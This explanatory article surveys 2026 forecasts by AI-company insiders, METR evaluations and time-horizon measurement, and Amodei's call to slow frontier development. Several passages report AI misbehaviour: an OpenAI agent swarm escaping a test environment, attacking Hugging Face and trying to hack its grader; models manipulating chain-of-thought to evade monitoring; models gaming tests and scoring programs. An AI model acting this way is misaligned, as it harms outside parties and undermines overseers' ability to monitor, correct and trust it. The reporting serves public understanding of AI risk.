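# How fast AI may become more powerful and more dangerous, and what industry insiders claim

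## Who counts as an insider, and what exactly is being forecast?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Most of these are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software, run experiments and work through long tasks with little supervision. Many of the people who build them expect machines that outperform humans at most mental work within a few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of the near future, notes that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) had all predicted such machines within five years. Some of the people building these systems also fear that humans will lose control of them. A forecast of when AI will reach some milestone is called a timeline.

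Outsiders can check only part of this, because companies have models they have not released. Those models matter for judging the trend as well as the latest score. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could still believe the pace of progress had hardly changed, but that the results of Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

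### Four kinds of speaker

An insider is someone with first-hand knowledge of unpublished work at a leading AI company. Executives, current employees and people who recently left all qualify, though they know different things. Outside evaluators also count if a company lets them see some of the same evidence.

Executives have the widest view, and nobody's information is more current. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. Mowshowitz quotes its list of what Anthropic shared, which includes figures on training and computing power, test scores of internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. A chief executive can presumably ask for any of this on any day, and also knows next year's budget and plans. But executives also raise money and decide how fast the company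 goes, so their statements about the future are partly statements of intent.

Current researchers and engineers often know one part of the work better than the chief executive does, and they learn about the rest from colleagues and internal reports. Their knowledge is also up to date. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that colleagues with the same employer, similar training and the same evidence still often disagree widely about how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. One employee's forecast is therefore a poor guide to what "the company" believes.

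Former staff are usually freer to talk, but their direct knowledge ends when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had already left OpenAI when the scenario came out in April 2025, so anything he saw there is at least twenty months old, which is a long time in this field. Sarma and colleagues note that four companies released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025 alone, and that each model briefly held top positions on standard tests before the next one overtook it. What former staff know about particular models is probably out of date within months, though their sense of how the company makes decisions may stay accurate for longer.

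How much evaluators see depends on the access a company gives them. For METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), an Anthropic model, evaluators relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. They also had ten business days to run a few tests of their own. Anthropic could then review and edit the text. Companies sometimes give more access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and in October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything itself, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and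 that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that even during the eleven-week visit, METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment but used free model access from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they rested on missing material.

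Evaluators' findings are also dated by the time anyone reads them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation as of 15 July. That gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while", Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published its review of one section on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report described.

### The milestones

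People who disagree about dates are often forecasting different events. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a 69-year gap due to the wording of the question.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the vaguest of the common terms, so a predicted date for it tells readers little without the speaker's definition. Roughly, it means AI that matches people across most mental work. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others compare AI with a typical worker, or with a well-educated adult on a battery of psychological tests. On one such scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

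The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones and defines two of them by what a company would choose to do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an AI that replaces programmers, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one that replaces researchers. The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding.

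| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than do without AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI |
| AGI | AI matches people across most mental work |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
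| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work |

AGI's place in this order is debatable. AGI requires ordinary human ability across a broad range of tasks, while a superhuman AI researcher must be extraordinary in one field but might be bad at others. Many forecasters expect the researcher first and the rest soon afterwards, since a company could use it to build more general systems.

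The term at the top of the table, "superintelligence", also causes confusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but uses the word for a system that can fully automate AI research. Someone who reserves the word for AI far ahead of humans at everything could accept all of Mowshowitz's technical expectations and still deny that superintelligence is likely in 2027.

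Recursive self-improvement has no row of its own because it is a process. AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, while people play a shrinking part. It comes in degrees. OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself", yet people still ran the research. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, which would make it roughly equivalent to the superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz concedes that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest.

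Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It isn't tied to any one row of the table. A system well short of superintelligence might cause it if people had handed over enough of their computers, money or weapons, and a superintelligence might never cause it if its makers had built it well. Mowshowitz distinguishes between a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the result, and a later, visible takeover. The point of no return could pass without anyone noticing.

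Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates for each capability: when it first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products and workplaces use it; and when society measurably changes. These dates can be far apart. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across the sector. Software spreads much faster, so the gaps may be shorter for AI. Still, a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

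### The measures

Insiders and their critics argue from a few measures whose names mislead newcomers. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. To measure it, METR's researchers pay professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

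An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes; on tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a colleague who knows the code. Succeeding half the time is also often not good enough. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR warns that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The measure is also getting harder to apply to the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant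 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes models the public cannot use. An index helps compare the pace of progress in different periods, because models soon reach the ceiling of any single benchmark. But its points have no everyday meaning, and most of the underlying tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work.

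Uplift is how much more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it, and it is hard to measure. One way is to ask people. In METR's AI usage survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. An experiment should be more reliable, but when METR tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, the experiment missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR's February 2026 uplift update reports that 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

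Uplift differs from research acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for coding and six for running experiments. AI that doubles coding speed saves two weeks, so the whole project goes only 1.25 times as fast. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

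### How to read a forecast

Some statements that sound like forecasts are goals, which companies often miss. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was aiming for superintelligence, but he gave no probability that it would succeed by any date.

Other statements give a date by which something is possible but not necessarily likely. "We could have it by 2027" is true even if the chance is only 10%. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline scenario rather than a possibility.

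Even a careful forecast, with a probability for every year, allows very different summaries. Take an invented forecaster who gives these chances for the arrival of some milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

The most likely single year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the event won't happen that year. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2029. A journalist could truthfully report either year. There is no average date, because the forecaster gives some probability to the event never happening.

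*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AI forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. He and his colleagues have since moved that forecast earlier.

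Forecasts also come with conditions, which headlines tend to drop. Lifland and colleagues made their August forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and their November ones on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose the invented forecaster's figures carry the same condition, and that she sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past 2030. Her overall chance for 2027 is then 70% of 25%, or 17.5%. By the end of 2030 it is 45.5%, so her median moves from 2029 to some time after 2030, although her view of the technology has not changed. A slowdown is a realistic possibility, since Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2026 having slowed some of their training to improve safety.

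### Why power and danger need separate evidence

A more powerful system can do more, but whether it is more dangerous also depends on what it tends to do when nobody is checking, who can use it and for what, and how good the safeguards are. Test scores and time horizons are evidence of how powerful a system is, but they leave most of the question of danger open.

Capability and danger do not always rise together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Sarma and colleagues argue that a system may be dangerous long before it is general. An AI that is poor at most jobs could still be very good at breaking into computers or helping someone with a biological weapon,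 so several companies have tied their safety rules to specific abilities like these instead of to AGI.

Danger is also much harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of how well their models behave, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

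## What do people inside the AI companies say is coming, and when?

Senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have predicted when AI will match or surpass humans, and most of their dates fall between 2027 and 2030. Far fewer insiders have estimated the probability of catastrophe.

### Dates for capabilities

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the earliest date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reports that Amodei believes AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. Amodei calls very powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates, work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly. In an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said this was just a few years away.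 In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that a narrower milestone, AI that builds the next generation of AI by itself, might be only one or two years away.

Amodei reasons mostly by extrapolation. He argues that public opinion swings between excitement and talk of AI "hitting a wall", while the underlying abilities rise smoothly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. He sees similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics and finance.

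Sam Altman of OpenAI told the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030, able to do things that people cannot. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman also thought it would become "very plausible" within another couple of years for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, which he said would start to feel like superintelligence. Altman's definition sets a much lower bar than the usual one, since AI could meet it, or could arguably have met it already, without being able to do most jobs.

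OpenAI as a company has a more precise target, which is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a post of 6 September 2026, it reported "strong progress" towards this and said that, by its own measures, it had met an earlier goal of an automated research intern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Such a system might still need a lot of supervision, and OpenAI might still much prefer its human researchers, so it would not necessarily be a superhuman AI researcher. In an essay published the same day, *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is "not 'getting there'" but keeping people involved in the process.

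Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, said at Davos in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans by the end of the decade. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in an October 2023 interview, and had held roughly that view for more than a decade. By AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of mental tasks people can typically do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive, but he did not give a year.

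| Speaker | Statement made | Milestone as the speaker describes it | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | AI better than humans at almost everything | By 2027 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AI that builds the next generation of AI by itself | Perhaps one or two years away |
| Dario Amodei | Early 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | A few years away |
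| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | September 2025 | Scientific discoveries humans cannot make on their own | "Very plausible" in a couple of years |
| Sam Altman | September 2025 | Extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot | By 2030, or he would be "very surprised" |
| OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist | September 2026 | AI researcher that sets its own questions and needs less supervision | March 2028, as a goal |
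| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | January 2026 | All the cognitive abilities of humans | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | October 2023 | The mental tasks people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight", no year |

The disagreement is hard to measure because only Hassabis and Legg attached probabilities. Hassabis's 2030 figure leaves an even chance that the milestone comes after this decade, possibly long after, while Amodei's 2027 statement contains no obvious allowance for being late. The two lab leaders therefore disagree by more than the three years between their dates. The gap between Hassabis and Legg may come mostly from different definitions. A machine that can do what people typically do should be easier to build than one with the full range of human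 abilities, including those of the best scientists, so it could plausibly arrive a couple of years earlier.

The insiders' forecasts are much closer to one another than to those of the wider field. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for AI outperforming humans at every task was 2047. That milestone is more demanding than most of those in the table, and the answers are now old, but different definitions alone probably do not explain a gap of nearly two decades.

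Some of the statements are also old, and the people who made them may have changed their minds since. Legg's forecast predates almost every model now in use, and Altman spoke a year before OpenAI reported that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing a large amount of its research work. By September 2026, the public argument among insiders had shifted from dates to whether anyone could make such systems safe in time.

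### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Pachocki's essay was one of the first signs of this. He wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody can assume it follows human principles by default. His most specific worry was about monitoring. Companies check for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. According to Kahn, Pachocki warned that this check is becoming less useful because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes finish complicated tasks without any. He concluded that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

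Pachocki did not think this settled the matter. He thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, but it isn't quite, because a somewhat smarter model could be safe enough to use and still help defend against a more dangerous one. But the argument depends on developers being able to trust the models they use for defence, and Pachocki's point about monitoring gives them less reason to.

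Two days later, on 8 September, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote publicly that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) says he posted this a few hours before the post that made headlines, so he was not replying to it.

That post came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He announced that he had resigned from Anthropic that day and said that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*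 (2026).

In the thread, Coxon predicted that AI systems would "soon" be superhuman, able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources, but he gave no year. He also wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press.

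Coxon also tried to explain why people who believe this keep working. He thought many at OpenAI had not really absorbed what is at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel locked in a race, because they expect everyone else to behave irresponsibly and so think they must get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He was fairly optimistic about agreements between American companies but less optimistic about avoiding a global race, and thought the world might need costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

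The next day he told CNN that he was afraid of people using AI to make AI more intelligent, not of today's models (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse*, 2026). His fear depends on a forecast about this recursive self-improvement, so someone who expects it to stall has reason to be much less worried.

Coxon published no documents or measurements. Pretraining staff probably know a lot about how quickly models are improving but less about how well the company's safety measures work, so his technical warning rests largely on a trend that he says everyone has seen. The more newsworthy part of the thread was his account of what his colleagues believe. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but colleagues can confirm or deny them, and several did so within hours.

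### Who agreed, and with what

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this at more than 10% within the next decade. His reason, in the post that Zeteo reproduces, was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. He also wrote that Anthropic, which Coxon had just accused of acting irresponsibly, was trying its best.

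The two men were also talking about different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, whereas Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If the risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. Hubinger might well think most of the risk falls early or late in that period, and "more than 10%" has no upper limit, but his figure does not imply that he thinks disaster before 2031 is likely.

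Others supported Coxon without giving a number. Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who previously worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that his view was "a common sentiment amongst my peers" and that there was no viable scientific plan yet for the risks of recursively self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to prevent this. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving.

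Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he saw a number of ways AI could go badly and called the current pace "frankly terrifying". He thought humanity would be quite lucky to find the narrow path between the bad outcomes and stay on it. Headlines about extinction covered both his post and Hubinger's, but Wolfe's concern includes disasters that people survive, and it depends more on how fast AI advances.

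People leaving AI companies had given similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed a departing colleague's view. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders, including Altman, had warned only days earlier that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

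*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) describes a split over the warning among scientists and in Washington, where the Pentagon rejected it. Among people with experience inside a leading company, the best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that extinction fears are misplaced. If LeCun is right about the technology, the feedback loop Coxon fears would stall. But LeCun's first-hand knowledge is now about a year old and comes from a different company.

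Amodei disagrees with his worried employees more subtly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. His view is compatible with Hubinger's forecast of more than 10%, which already includes a guess about which choices people will make. Amodei is describing what would happen if they made good ones.

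### How many insiders think this?

Nobody knows what people inside the AI companies think on average. Zeteo lists nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who publicly warned about AI within 72 hours. But the leading companies employ thousands of people, and these nine chose to speak, so their views can't be used to estimate the average. The bias could run in either direction. A colleague who puts the risk at 0.1% had little reason to join a thread about extinction, but fear of losing a job or a friendship may also have kept people quiet who put it at 30%.

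The posts do at least show that some people at three rival companies are seriously concerned, including both people who work on making AI safe and people who make it more capable. Wang's remark about peers, Turner's about "many researchers" and Coxon's about private fears all suggest that colleagues share this concern, and Wang and Turner both had experience of DeepMind, where Coxon had not worked. But people tend to talk most with colleagues who share their interests, so an alignment researcher's circle may be much more worried than the team that runs the data centres.

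There seems to be no published survey that asks a representative sample of staff at the leading AI companies when they expect AGI or how likely they think catastrophe is. The nearest substitute covers AI researchers more broadly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This suggests that the unease extends well beyond a few vocal employees, but it doesn't show how likely researchers think catastrophe is. Someone might favour slowing down because of a 1% risk or a 50% risk, or because of worries about jobs.

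### Amodei's call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. In January he had already described AI as an existential risk, but had considered slowing or stopping its development basically impossible, since autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, calls the essay a turning point because of this change in position. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind.

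Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. He believes that this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second is an incident that summer in which many OpenAI agents working together as a swarm broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei says they attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei does not find that reassuring, because a swarm with the same tendencies and greater abilities could have done catastrophic harm, and other companies, including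 his own, have had similar though less severe incidents.

Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. Counting from the essay's publication, that means between March and September 2027, the most immediate date in any of these statements. He suggests the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and that its potential scale would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

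In this warning, Amodei estimates enormous economic damage. He does not predict human extinction in 2027 or call the takeover likely. He describes what a swarm might be able to do, and the takeover would also require developers to leave the misbehaviour uncorrected and let the swarm loose. The warning is easy to misread, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions it as an example of the essay's "doom scenarios". If September 2027 passes quietly, Amodei may have overestimated the technology, or companies may have taken the warning seriously.

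In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing down, but he now favors it because researchers could make better use of the extra time. Earlier models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them for signs of danger was, he writes, like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. Someone who shares his view of the danger could still doubt this, since it assumes that a year of research on current models would teach people how to control much more capable ones.

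By "pacing the frontier" Amodei does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and without conditions.
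2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

He acknowledges that the second step has a limit. Without an international agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of their authoritarian rivals, chiefly those in China. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects that have not slowed down to take the lead and create a serious security risk.

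### The replies

The other large laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had deliberately stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

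Altman was already moving this way before Amodei's essay. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, published the day before the essay, that he had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that after the essay he promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged that the shift would have downsides but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

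David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied late that Saturday that the companies needed nobody's permission, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies that helped write them. Sacks would rather discipline the industry through product liability than through government approval of new models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

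Sacks was right that any company can slow its own work, and Cotra notes that both firms had slowed some of their training by then. But a company that refuses to slow down further on its own may still believe the danger is real and expect less careful rivals to overtake it, which is how Coxon described the thinking at Anthropic. Liability is also a weak deterrent against damage larger than any company could pay for.

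A joint slowdown could break competition law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. By 20 September four consumers had sued. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having agreed to slow AI, and that they based the complaint on the companies' public statements. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also attacked the plan as "cartel-like", according to *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (Information Age, 2026). Kass was objecting to the remedy, so his criticism is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

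In his November essay, Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing of frontier development, and "speed limits" that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He and Coxon agree that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Coxon had thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because the benefits are so large.

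## How fast are AI systems improving on public measures?

Amodei's case for slowing down rests on his claim that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026. Outsiders can test part of this claim with published measurements. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The meaning of the 27-hour figure depends on how METR calculates it.

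### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. The tasks are self-contained, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience make timed attempts at them. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, METR treats the task as two hours long.

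METR says its staff next connect the AI model to software tools, adjust the set-up on a small batch of practice tasks, and run the model six times on every task in the main set. They then look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct those scores.

METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its success to the length of the task:

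log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human needs to do the task and p is the model's chance of success. The left-hand side is the log odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The constant α sets how high the curve starts, and β is how far the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

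A hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.5 would succeed at 62% of four-hour tasks and 38% of 16-hour tasks. It would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of 70 minutes. For real models, the horizon can shrink even more when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 14 hours for 50% success but only one hour for 80%.

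METR fits these curves without using release dates and plots the resulting horizons against time only afterwards, so the method does not build in exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not challenge the growth.

### From one hour to 27

METR's first set had 170 tasks. On those, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

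In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. On the new set, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend became steeper because newer models' horizons rose and older models' horizons fell, although the models themselves had not changed.

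Even the larger set soon had too few difficult tasks. Once a model solves most of the longest ones, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a few results can move it a long way. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours, slightly less than Todd's figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and had to estimate how long the others would take. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

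Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR still released harder tasks in November. Some are far longer than the old ones and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

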